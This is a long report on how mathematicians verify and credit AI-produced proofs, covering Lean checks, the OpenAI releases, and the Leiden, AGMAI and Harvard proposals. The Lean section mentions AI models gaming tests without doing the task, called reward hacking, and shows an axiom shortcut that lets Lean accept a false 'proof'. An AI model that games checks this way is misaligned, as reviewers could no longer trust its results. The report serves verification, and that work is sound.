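Other AI models can provide an easy first check. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Idrissi (2026) says in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models' objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive because their errors are not independent. Suppose three models each miss one error in five. All three would miss the same error only once in 125 cases if their misses were independent, but they could jointly miss nearly one in five if they all struggle with the same kinds of step.

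### What does a Lean check settle?

Writing the proof in Lean, the proof-checking software, would have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have required a proof that the count was zero and no such proof exists. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. It also warns readers to run several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. By 12 November nobody had run all of these tests systematically on OpenAI's release, although Buzzard had no reason to think the code would fail them.

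One test is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without reporting an error. Very large projects need unusually powerful computers for this. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. His outside check therefore depended on the company whose work he was checking. The programme could avoid this by paying for suitable machines. Usage credits would not help, because compiling Lean code requires processors and memory, not an AI model.

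Other people must also be able to repeat the check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide to judging a claimed proof, asks for a complete project with files that specify the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. Without those files, code that compiles on the author's computer may fail on someone else's.

Code can also compile because it assumes what it is supposed to prove:

```
axiom shortcut : 1 + 1 = 3
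theorem impossible : 1 + 1 = 3 := shortcut
#print axioms impossible
```

The first line makes 1 + 1 = 3 an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof, and the second uses that axiom to "prove" it. Lean reports no error because it lets users add axioms. The third line lists everything the theorem assumes, including "shortcut". This command is essential in a project of a million lines, where nobody would find such an assumption by reading. The risk is real with AI models, which sometimes pass a test without doing the task, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

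Lean can have soundness bugs, which are flaws that can let it accept an invalid proof. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one in August 2026. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by running a second, independently written checker on the same proof.

Some tools combine several tests. One of them, Comparator, takes one file with the statement of a theorem and another with the proof, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement from permitted assumptions. A reader can then ignore most of the code and study the statement. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists work on the zeta function whose formal proofs passed Comparator's checks.

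### Does the formal theorem say what people think it says?

Even a Lean expert can get a statement wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone's definitions accidentally forced a and b to be equal positive numbers. The theorem would then say only that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ, which a student can prove in a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Wiles's theorem.

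Readers have less to check for such a mistake when Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contains the concepts in a theorem, because the statement can then be very short. Otherwise, whoever writes the formal proof has to define the missing concepts, and readers have to check every definition.

| Formal statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's October result on the zeta function | Nine lines, which use Mathlib's own definition of the function |
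| The classification of finite simple groups, from Axiom Math | About 5,600 lines of definitions, among more than 250,000 lines of imported code |
| The Hodge conjecture (the statement only, without a proof) | More than 10,000 lines |

The classification lists all finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of Axiom's definitions for it. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. His reasoning holds for some mistakes. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would accept no proof. But if a definition were loose enough to let in groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would become easier to prove, and only a careful reader would notice the mistake.

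At 100 lines an hour, reading the 5,600 lines would take 56 hours and cost a little over $2,000 at the postdoc's salary of $80,000 a year assumed earlier. That is affordable, but it is difficult to find someone who knows both Lean and the less familiar groups on the list. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing mathematical practice, which seems right while so much depends on people reading the definitions.

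A paper can also claim more than its formal proof covers. In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that if you can stretch and bend a space into a four-dimensional sphere, you can also do it smoothly, without creases. One exception is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. But the six papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many exceptions, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains. Lean's check covered only one sphere, so people still have to check the broader claims in some other way.

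### How many of the October results have formal proofs?

Published figures for Lean proofs in the October release differ because they count different things. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42 percent of the 372 main results (one for each result family), or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. Xena reported a month later that about 45 percent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them, so the later figure may also include proofs added since the first count.

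| What the figure counts | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Main results with a complete Lean proof | 42% of 372 | 156 |
| Papers with any Lean code | 45% of 722 | 325 |
| Theorems with Lean code | Not given | 290 |
| Theorems with Lean code that states the paper's main theorem | Not given | 252 |

The last two rows also come from Xena. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. The 290 theorems may correspond to more than 290 papers if some papers share code. The 156 complete results can include 252 theorems because a result family contains about two manuscripts on average, each with its own main theorem.

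Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, is one of the 38. OpenAI's paper proves it in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of that paper. Buzzard says this is already impressive and points out that OpenAI never said the code covered the whole conjecture.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 103 of the result families by subject and puts a "Lean" badge on those with a formalization. The guide is very useful for finding papers in one's own field, but the badge can mislead readers because it does not guarantee that Lean has checked the main result.

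The share of AI-produced proofs that have formal versions will probably rise quickly. AI models can now turn ordinary proofs into Lean code, which Kakaes called "autoformalizing" in *Quanta*'s dispatch of 11 November. OpenAI had a Lean version of its local smoothing proof a day after finding it. The programme would therefore be unwise to spend much of its money on specialists who check long proofs line by line. Those specialists could do more good by checking the formal statements and working out the ideas in the proofs.

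Seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, are sympathetic to the idea of formalizing all of mathematics but deeply worried by calls to do it as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Definitions are one likely source of trouble. If models write several incompatible definitions of the same object, mathematicians cannot easily combine the proofs that use them, and replacing a definition later means repairing every proof built on it.

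### Is the result new, and does the paper give credit?

Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether someone had already proved the theorem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called this a misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the answers, and OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

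A Lean check would not have prevented this embarrassment, because Lean accepts any correct proof, even an old one. A model that can find forgotten papers can help avoid a repeat by searching for earlier versions of a new theorem. An expert can then decide whether the older argument is the same.

It is harder to check whether a proof credits earlier work than whether its result is new, because a new theorem may use old ideas. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was new, but a mathematician quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* complained that the paper did not properly cite closely related ideas. Finding such an omission, as in the August dispute over sphere packing, requires a reader who can recognise an argument in different notation, usually someone who has worked in the area for years. With its October release,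 OpenAI committed to better citations and clearer exposition in future papers.

### Finding the idea in a proof

Terence Tao argues that proofs are becoming plentiful while understanding is not. If companies publish ten times as many proofs, mathematicians will not have ten times as many hours to read them, try examples and work out why each step is there.

The October proof that no general procedure can decide which equations have solutions in fractions illustrates what readers need to extract from a proof. Mathematicians already knew this for whole numbers, so an obvious approach was to find extra equations that have a solution only when an unknown is a whole number. You could add these to any whole-number problem, so a procedure for fractions would also solve every whole-number problem, which is impossible.

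Nobody had found suitable extra equations, so this approach was stuck. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof avoids the need for them. This is immediately useful to specialists, who now know that the obstacle they had struggled with for decades can be avoided. But they still don't know what the model did instead. Someone has to work through the proof and its two supporting manuscripts to find out, and then describe the new method well enough for others to try it on different problems.

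The paper on the zeta result proves a new sieve, a technique for counting primes or similar numbers by removing the unwanted ones, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. In a digest of some of the new results, posted two days after the release, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving so strong a partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The bound for the zeta function is now out of date. The sieve and the way of combining the two methods could still be useful elsewhere, but only to people who understand them.

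Some philosophers think that a proof without this understanding does not count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. They point out that human proofs are often full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, which readers fill in or correct from shared background knowledge.

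Their argument explains well why mathematicians want more than a certificate of correctness, but it does not require a new definition of "proof". If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone finds the proof enlightening, and mathematicians can rely on it in their own work. A more practical reason to want understanding is that people who understand a proof can often repair it if it fails, as Wiles and Taylor did, while someone who knows only that it has failed has to start again.

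### Shepherds and ProofForum

OpenAI changed how it publishes after the October release. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising the company had called that release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI's next three results, on 26 October, were in mathematics, computer science and physics. Its "shepherds", the outside experts who organise groups to understand a result, advised three different release strategies for them.

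It makes sense to treat the three differently. Lean had already checked the local smoothing proof, so its readers could concentrate on the idea. Computer scientists also had to work out which conclusions they could still use without the exponential time hypothesis. Physicists have to judge whether the mathematical objects in the quantum chromodynamics manuscript are the ones they mean.

A shepherd can divide a long paper among people with different skills and give everyone else someone to ask. This should save a lot of duplicated effort, because many people would otherwise get stuck separately on the same badly explained step. The companion paper on the unit distance proof served a similar purpose in May.

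The method has two limits. OpenAI chose the results and approached the experts, so the company decided which parts of mathematics got organised attention. Also, 372 results would need far more shepherds than three. The Simons Foundation could help with both problems by paying for shepherds through institutes and letting mathematicians choose the results. It could also wait a few months to see which results people want to use.

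ProofForum is an attempt to organise the work without a company. Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, built the website with friends and colleagues in about a month. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes it as a place where mathematicians can openly examine, discuss, correct and attribute AI-produced mathematics, and eventually validate it. He does not think the existing publication system was designed for what may be coming.

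Trombetti is also interested in who contributed what. Someone may choose a problem, write hundreds of prompts and select the final argument, while a model writes all the mathematics. An ordinary list of authors cannot show this division of work. A public discussion can record who found an error, who repaired it and who explained the main idea, which would help people get credit for work that journals rarely recognise.

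Openness is ProofForum's main advantage over shepherds. A doctoral student in a country with no mathematics institute could point out a wrong sign, and every later reader would see the correction. OpenAI has said it is exploring community-hosted alternatives to its own repository, and a site like this could be one. But if the few experts in a subject are busy, a proof may go years without comments, and visitors could mistake the silence for approval. The programme could help by paying specialists to write reports for the site, including reports that record only how far the specialist has read.

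### What can workshops and training add?

Training could quickly increase the number of people who can judge a formal proof. A mathematician does not need to write Lean fluently to read a nine-line statement, list a theorem's assumptions and notice that a definition allows zero. A workshop of a week or two could teach these skills to people who already know the mathematics, since few people have both.

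Mathematicians can also learn to check their own papers. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI models now let them do this formally. He uses Lean to improve his own research, and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to one of the best AI models. Buzzard says in his introduction to the post that in 2024 he would probably not have believed this could be normal by 2026. Workshops could teach the method to people who would never work through the instructions alone. If authors then submitted formal proofs with their papers, referees would have more time for AI-produced results.

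Workshops are also good for finding the idea in a proof that several people have already started to read. One participant may know the sieve in the zeta paper and another the methods it combines, and they can explain them to each other in an afternoon. Larger events are better for exchanging views, another of the programme's aims. Their audiences can discuss what mathematicians want from AI but are too big to go through a 199-page proof together. A Royal Society meeting on AI and mathematics in the autumn, for example, filled a lecture hall and drew more than 750 people online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

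Neither format can replace months of preparation. The participants in the Simons Foundation's 2025 Lean workshop finished so quickly because they started with a blueprint of a proof that mathematicians already understood. A new AI-produced proof has no such blueprint. Before 20 people can use a week well, one or two specialists have to identify the main steps, which ones look doubtful and what background the others will need. The programme would get more from its workshops if each grant also paid for a few months of this preparation, and for someone to write up the explanation afterwards.

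## What standards for AI use in mathematics have been proposed?

The programme also aims to help mathematicians develop shared standards, and they already have several drafts to work from. In June 2026 an international group published the Leiden declaration, which mainly concerns how mathematicians and their organisations should behave. In September AGMAI advised AI companies on how to release results, and in October a summit at Harvard recommended changes to hiring and credit. All three groups want people to remain responsible for mathematics, but they differ over what to do with a proof that nobody understands and how closely to work with AI companies.

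### The Leiden declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center, a conference centre at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Michael Harris of Columbia University, wrote on his blog siliconreckoner that the sixteen had extremely varied relations to AI. Another, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Sloman (2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that he had never known so much debate over such a short text.

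Its main rules for individual mathematicians are:

- Add a section to each paper that discloses the tools used, including language models, proof assistants such as Lean, and other mathematical software.
- Take full responsibility for the paper's correctness and its citations, whatever a model contributed.
- Do not name an AI system as an author or give it credit.
- Make an active effort to find the sources behind a model's ideas, and admit in the paper if you cannot.

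A mathematician who gets a useful lemma from ChatGPT would have to disclose that, take responsibility for the lemma as if it were her own, and look for an earlier paper that contains it. The search could easily take longer than getting the lemma did.

The Leiden text asks more of mathematical societies and research funders. It calls for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role. It suggests that societies might require a human description of the central arguments of an AI-produced proof, and a formal proof where appropriate. It also opposes training AI models on mathematicians' work without consent.

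The declaration asks non-profit funders, such as the Simons Foundation, to consider the values it sets out when they evaluate joint projects between academics and companies. The foundation could use this as a test for grant applications, but its own partnership would have trouble passing, because OpenAI has repeatedly announced major results on its website before any peer review, a practice the declaration criticises.

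The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main global organisation for mathematics, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The European Mathematical Society also welcomed it in *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The declaration had 2,616 signatories in June, including Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

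The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, shares the declaration's values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve mathematical culture than mathematical values. The rule about peer-reviewed venues is open to this criticism. Journals are one way to establish that a proof is correct and worth reading, but a formal proof with a good public explanation might do this as well.

The declaration has also dated quickly. It addresses AI as it stood in May 2026, and its rules for individuals assume that every paper has a human author who can answer for it. Four months later, OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts that had no such author.

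### How AGMAI began

OpenAI originally wanted an external advisory board and approached several mathematicians. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, and the mathematicians then invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) named the nine members on 21 September: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Tim Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood.

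The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts AGMAI and helps with computing, legal questions and communications. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, but no company has to take it.

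OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, also from 21 September, announced that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release such results. It asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations eight days later.

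The replies are useful evidence of opinion but not a representative poll, because people chose whether to fill in the form. AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents, which may be less than half, supported its recommendations. Respondents also had to answer before OpenAI published the manuscripts, so they could not know how hard the manuscripts would be to read.

### What AGMAI recommended and what OpenAI did

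AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that outside researchers cannot use. OpenAI did not stop, and argued in its post of 6 October that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields.

AHM's charge that OpenAI ignored AGMAI is based on this request. AGMAI wrote everything after the request for companies that do not comply with it, so OpenAI could reject the request and still follow the rest. That is roughly what OpenAI claimed to have done when it wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's advice.

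The rest of the advice starts from three principles. Companies should release significant results as soon as possible. If nobody understands a result yet, the company must take responsibility for making sure people come to understand it, and should help pay for the work. Mathematicians, not the companies, should lead that work.

AGMAI wants papers that a mathematician fully understands to go through the usual procedure of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. It makes five further requests about papers that nobody understands.

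The company should first improve the paper. It should search the literature and cite whoever introduced each idea first, even if the model rediscovered it independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof in ordinary mathematical style, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. OpenAI's October release fell well short of this on at least one major result, the unique games proof that Dana Moshkovitz had struggled to read. AGMAI thinks language models make substantial improvements easy, so a lack of time or money is a poor reason to skip them.

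AGMAI also wants results in a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers, a record of changes and preferably room for comments. OpenAI's GitHub repository records changes and has rules for citation, but OpenAI controls it. arXiv is the obvious alternative, but five days earlier it had begun to limit each submitter to two papers a month. Without an exemption, one person would have needed 30 years to submit all 722 manuscripts.

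The third request is that each result come with the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. OpenAI estimated the computing used, but it gave prompts and reasoning summaries for fewer than 3 percent of the 372 results. Its announcement identified the model only as an "internal frontier model".

Fourth, AGMAI asks for formal proofs as far as possible. If formal proofs would delay a release too much, the company should clearly state what it has and has not formalized. Fewer than half of OpenAI's main results had a complete Lean proof at first. AGMAI also suggests including data that link each theorem in a paper to its counterpart in the code. Such data would have prevented any confusion over Lech's conjecture.

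Finally, companies should explain how they chose their problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI published statistics on its attempts, which was a real improvement on August, but a total is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems were. If 3,000 of the 4,000 problems had been nearly impossible, the model's success rate on the rest would have been about 23 percent instead of 6, which would suggest a much more capable system.

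### Money and access

The programme closely follows AGMAI's advice on funding. AGMAI wanted existing non-profit institutions with established ways of distributing grants to choose which projects get money, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself. The Simons Foundation is such an institution.

The programme's size fits the advice less well. AGMAI thinks a company's support should depend on the importance and complexity of what it releases, since these determine how much work other people have to do. The $15 million is fixed, while OpenAI keeps publishing. An agreement to contribute more money with each large release would fit the advice better. It would also give a company a financial reason to consider how much it publishes at once, although it might tempt it to keep results secret.

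AGMAI also told the companies that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models, according to a summary by Capucci (2026). OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, from 16 November, goes some way towards this. It offers 50,000 new grants, each of which gives a researcher and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary paid subscription. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data shared through the scheme, which should reassure people who want to ask about unfinished proofs. But the grants are first-come, first-served, and the subscription does not include the unreleased models that OpenAI's own researchers use.

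### The release of 26 October

OpenAI's next release was closer to AGMAI's advice. It contained three results instead of hundreds, and OpenAI took its shepherds' advice on how to publish each one. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof, with a Lean version, eight days after finding it. That is a reasonable compromise between the speed and the careful preparation that AGMAI wants.

OpenAI and AGMAI still disagreed on two points. OpenAI continued to test its models on advanced problems, and it had picked the shepherds itself, whereas AGMAI wants mathematicians to lead.

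### The Harvard summit

The summit on 22–23 October focused more on universities. Its 32 participants split into five working groups on research evaluation and publishing, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI companies. Their most practical proposals concern what mathematicians get credit for.

Departments have long hired and promoted people mainly for proving theorems. Harvard CMSA recommends that mathematicians stop valuing the first proof of a result most, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It also recommends that departments credit explaining proofs, asking good new questions, writing formal proofs and maintaining shared projects. Partial progress and independent proofs should count even if an AI model has produced overlapping work. This would help mathematicians whose conjectures a model might prove first,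 a concern raised in the Caltech letter.

The summit's participants want hiring committees to include these contributions in their criteria. Candidates might submit an explanatory video or a statement about how they communicate mathematics. Departments might also accept research statements without future plans, which is sensible because a model may solve the planned problems before the job starts.

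These changes would make the programme much easier to carry out. A postdoc who spends six months turning an AI-produced proof into readable mathematics needs future employers to value that work. If hiring committees still count only new theorems, ambitious young mathematicians would be wise to refuse the job, even if the grant pays well.

Besides reusable formal libraries, the participants want lasting partnerships between universities, government and companies, with mathematicians setting the direction. They suggest flexible leave, joint appointments and internships to make moving between sectors easier. They also want mathematicians to keep opportunities for people to contribute without AI tools.

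Some of the same people have shaped several of these proposals. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the 24 mathematicians who met in September to discuss doctoral training, including Wood and Vakil from AGMAI and Bryna Kra, a co-author of the Leiden declaration. The overlap may make the drafts easier to combine, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence of what the whole profession thinks.

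### Where the proposals agree and conflict

The table compares the proposals on four points.

| | Leiden declaration | AGMAI | Harvard CMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | A section in each paper on the tools used | The model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result, and the number of failures | For large groups, possibly a list of who did what |
| Duty to understand the proof | Human authors answer for its correctness | Authors understand and verify it; if nobody does, the company supports others who try | Authors understand it collectively, unless they have clearly separate roles |
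| Credit | For people only, with an active search for a model's sources | Companies cite whoever introduced each idea | For explanation and formalization as well as new theorems |
| Access to models | Public computing, and open or smaller tools where they are good enough | Equitable access to the companies' best models | Shared resources and partnerships, with room for work without AI |

All three would hold mathematicians responsible for errors in AI-written proofs they put their names to. Dutch mathematicians reached the same view in a draft for a workshop on 4 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that people must remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness.

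The hardest conflict is over a proof that nobody understands. Under the Leiden rules, it does not belong in the literature because no human author can take responsibility for it. AGMAI says the company should still release it promptly. AGMAI's approach is better once such a proof exists, since keeping it secret would leave people working for years on a problem that a company had already solved. But the Leiden rule is right for an individual who chooses to write a paper with AI, because they can wait until they understand the proof.

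The two rules could work together if mathematicians treated the company's manuscript as data, as OpenAI did on 26 October, and kept the word "paper" for a later account by someone who understands it. Under the Harvard proposals, whoever wrote that account would get substantial credit.

Citation is a smaller problem. AGMAI wants companies to cite the papers that first introduced an idea, while Harvard CMSA advises people who use a result to cite whatever will help their readers most. If Moshkovitz wrote a clear account of the unique games proof, a computer scientist who followed the Harvard advice could cite her alone. That would help readers, but they might not learn where the result came from or which earlier mathematicians' ideas the model used. Citing the original work as well would solve this and add only one line.

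The groups also disagree about partnerships with AI companies. The Leiden group worries that universities short of money will accept unequal terms, so it wants legal help for the researchers involved and public laboratories that are financially independent of industry. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether an open or smaller model would be good enough, even if it takes longer. The Harvard participants are keener on partnerships. The programme is closer to the Harvard position, because its usage credits draw mathematicians towards proprietary models. The foundation could address some of the Leiden group's concerns by letting grantees spend cash on open models and by offering them independent legal advice.

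### Who could enforce the standards

Most of these proposals are voluntary. Of the new rules, arXiv's submission limit has the most immediate force, because the site can refuse a paper. Each person can submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris (2026) announced the limit on 1 October as a stopgap, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests. Authors may still use AI as a research tool.

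Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. This is a fair complaint from a productive researcher, but moderators can screen only the papers they have time for. The rule is also easy to get around. It applies only to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October despite the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by less than 1 percent. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell. It cannot cap the total in any case, because 21,000 people who each submit two papers would produce 42,000.

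Journals can refuse papers that lack a disclosure section. Many already have guidelines on disclosure, and the Leiden authors list related material from the IMU's publishing committee, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the American Mathematical Society. However, editors will struggle to catch authors who don't disclose that they used a model. It is easier to test whether authors understand their own proof, since a referee or a seminar audience can ask them why a step works. But that takes time, and Sloman reports that editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

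Mathematicians have less power over the companies, but they can set conditions on something the companies want. First Proof, a project that tests language models on research-level mathematics, requires access and transparency from any company that enters its second round, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. This can work as long as companies value the project's evaluation, but a company that can announce a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem on its own website may not need it.

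The Simons Foundation is better placed than most to put the draft standards into practice. It could require grantees to disclose the tools they use, publish their explanations openly and state which parts of a proof they have checked. It could also ask OpenAI and Anthropic to release the prompts and reasoning summaries for every result its grantees study. The companies could refuse, but they would be withholding material from the people they are paying to understand their results.

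## Was the pledge a response to the backlash, and should mathematicians accept it?

OpenAI's $5 million was probably in large part a response to criticism. The evidence is circumstantial, and it is weaker for Anthropic and the Simons Foundation. The motive matters because a company that gives money to quiet its critics may stop when the criticism fades. But the motive alone doesn't determine whether mathematicians should accept the money, since a grant pays a postdoc's salary whatever the donor's reasons.

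### What Euronews reported

The day after the announcement, Euronews described the pledge as an attempt to deal with the backlash in an article headlined *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026). The article also carried another headline, "After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation", which indicates only that the pledge followed the backlash.

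Euronews quoted AHM below the headline as saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work. AHM was writing about the 722 manuscripts on 7 October, eight days before the funders announced the programme. The quotation is therefore not a reaction to the pledge, though it is good evidence that OpenAI had angry critics.

Stenlund points to an earlier cause, the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. He writes that the criticism is seen as a reason for the donation, but does not say who sees it that way. He also reports that OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work.

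Stenlund, citing Euronews, adds that AHM accused OpenAI of plagiarism. AHM's statement of 7 October described OpenAI as a company defending lawsuits over plagiarism, copyright and trademarks, but did not accuse it of plagiarising mathematics.

The funders give other reasons. On 21 September OpenAI wrote that its model's progress had surprised the company's mathematicians, and that they had begun to discuss how to inform the field so that it could prepare and adapt. The Simons Foundation presents the programme as help with the rapid rise of AI. These reasons are compatible with Euronews' account, because a company may decide to help a field adapt after the field complains.

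### What the order of events can show

The best evidence for Euronews' account comes from Martin Hairer, one of AGMAI's nine members, who writes that the original impetus for the group was OpenAI's response to the Fields Medallists' declaration. So OpenAI had already changed its behaviour once because of that criticism, and had done so within ten days. Eight days after its launch, AGMAI advised companies to pay for people to understand their results. A week later OpenAI promised to fund workshops, and nine days after that the three funders announced the programme.

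The kind of support also suggests that the critics had influence, though the backlash explains OpenAI's cash better than its offer of models and compute. Both companies were already offering researchers free or cheap access to their models before September, so the declaration cannot explain those offers. But OpenAI promised money for understanding AI-produced results only after AGMAI had asked for it.

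AHM's statement came a day after OpenAI's promise, so it cannot have prompted that promise. It might have affected how much OpenAI pledged or how quickly the funders made their announcement.

There is little evidence of when the talks began. The foundation last edited its announcement on 14 October, so the partners had presumably agreed by then. The name of an image file on that page includes "SF-OpenAi" but not Anthropic, which might mean that Anthropic joined late or just that someone wanted a short file name.

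Three organisations would normally need several weeks to agree on a $15 million pledge, which suggests that they were talking by late September. If the talks began in August, the declaration did not prompt them, although that month's disputes over credit could have. Even an early start would not rule out the backlash as a motive, because OpenAI could have begun the talks for another reason and then hurried them because of the backlash. Dated letters showing who approached whom, and why, would be much better evidence than the timing.

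OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to mathematicians to want good publicity. Realtid, the Swedish news site that published Stenlund's article, carried reports that same week that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Does the explanation fit Anthropic and the foundation?

Anthropic faced less criticism than OpenAI. AHM's October statement is only about OpenAI. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, one of the two people complaining was Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). He had done the work privately, so the dispute did not directly involve Anthropic, but it probably made the company look better than OpenAI.

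Critics also found fault with Anthropic. It had agreed to sponsor the Caltech Mathathon and had used an unreleased version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, as Axios reported. The declaration Tao published was also aimed at AI companies in general.

Rivalry may better explain Anthropic's part. Axios reports that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Companies that watch each other this closely would not want a competitor to be the only one supporting mathematicians. This is a guess, but it would also explain why two competitors appear in the same announcement.

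The foundation had no comparable quarrel with mathematicians. It had paid for Lean's development since 2023, and on 1 September, ten days before the declaration, it invited proposals for research that uses Empire AI, the computing centre in New York State. The backlash may still have affected the timing of its pledge, since thousands of the people it supports had signed a protest and it had good reason to ask what they needed.

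### What the critics wanted and what they got

The critics did not all want the same things. The table sets their main requests against the reported terms of the programme.

| Request | Made by | The programme |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for people to understand AI-produced results | AGMAI | Does this, with a fixed total |
| Let an existing non-profit choose the projects | AGMAI | The foundation oversees the awards |
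| Give all mathematicians fair access to the best models | AGMAI | Gives access only to researchers with foundation support |
| Provide public funding and public computing | Leiden declaration | Uses private money and the companies' compute |
| Provide legal resources for academics | Leiden declaration | Not in the reported terms |
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | AGMAI | No change |
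| Stop rushing to announce results | Fields Medallists | No change |
| Stop working with OpenAI | AHM | Gives mathematicians a new reason to work with its models |

The pledge most closely matches AGMAI's advice on funding, which the group published 16 days before the announcement. The funders may have followed that advice or may already have been planning something similar.

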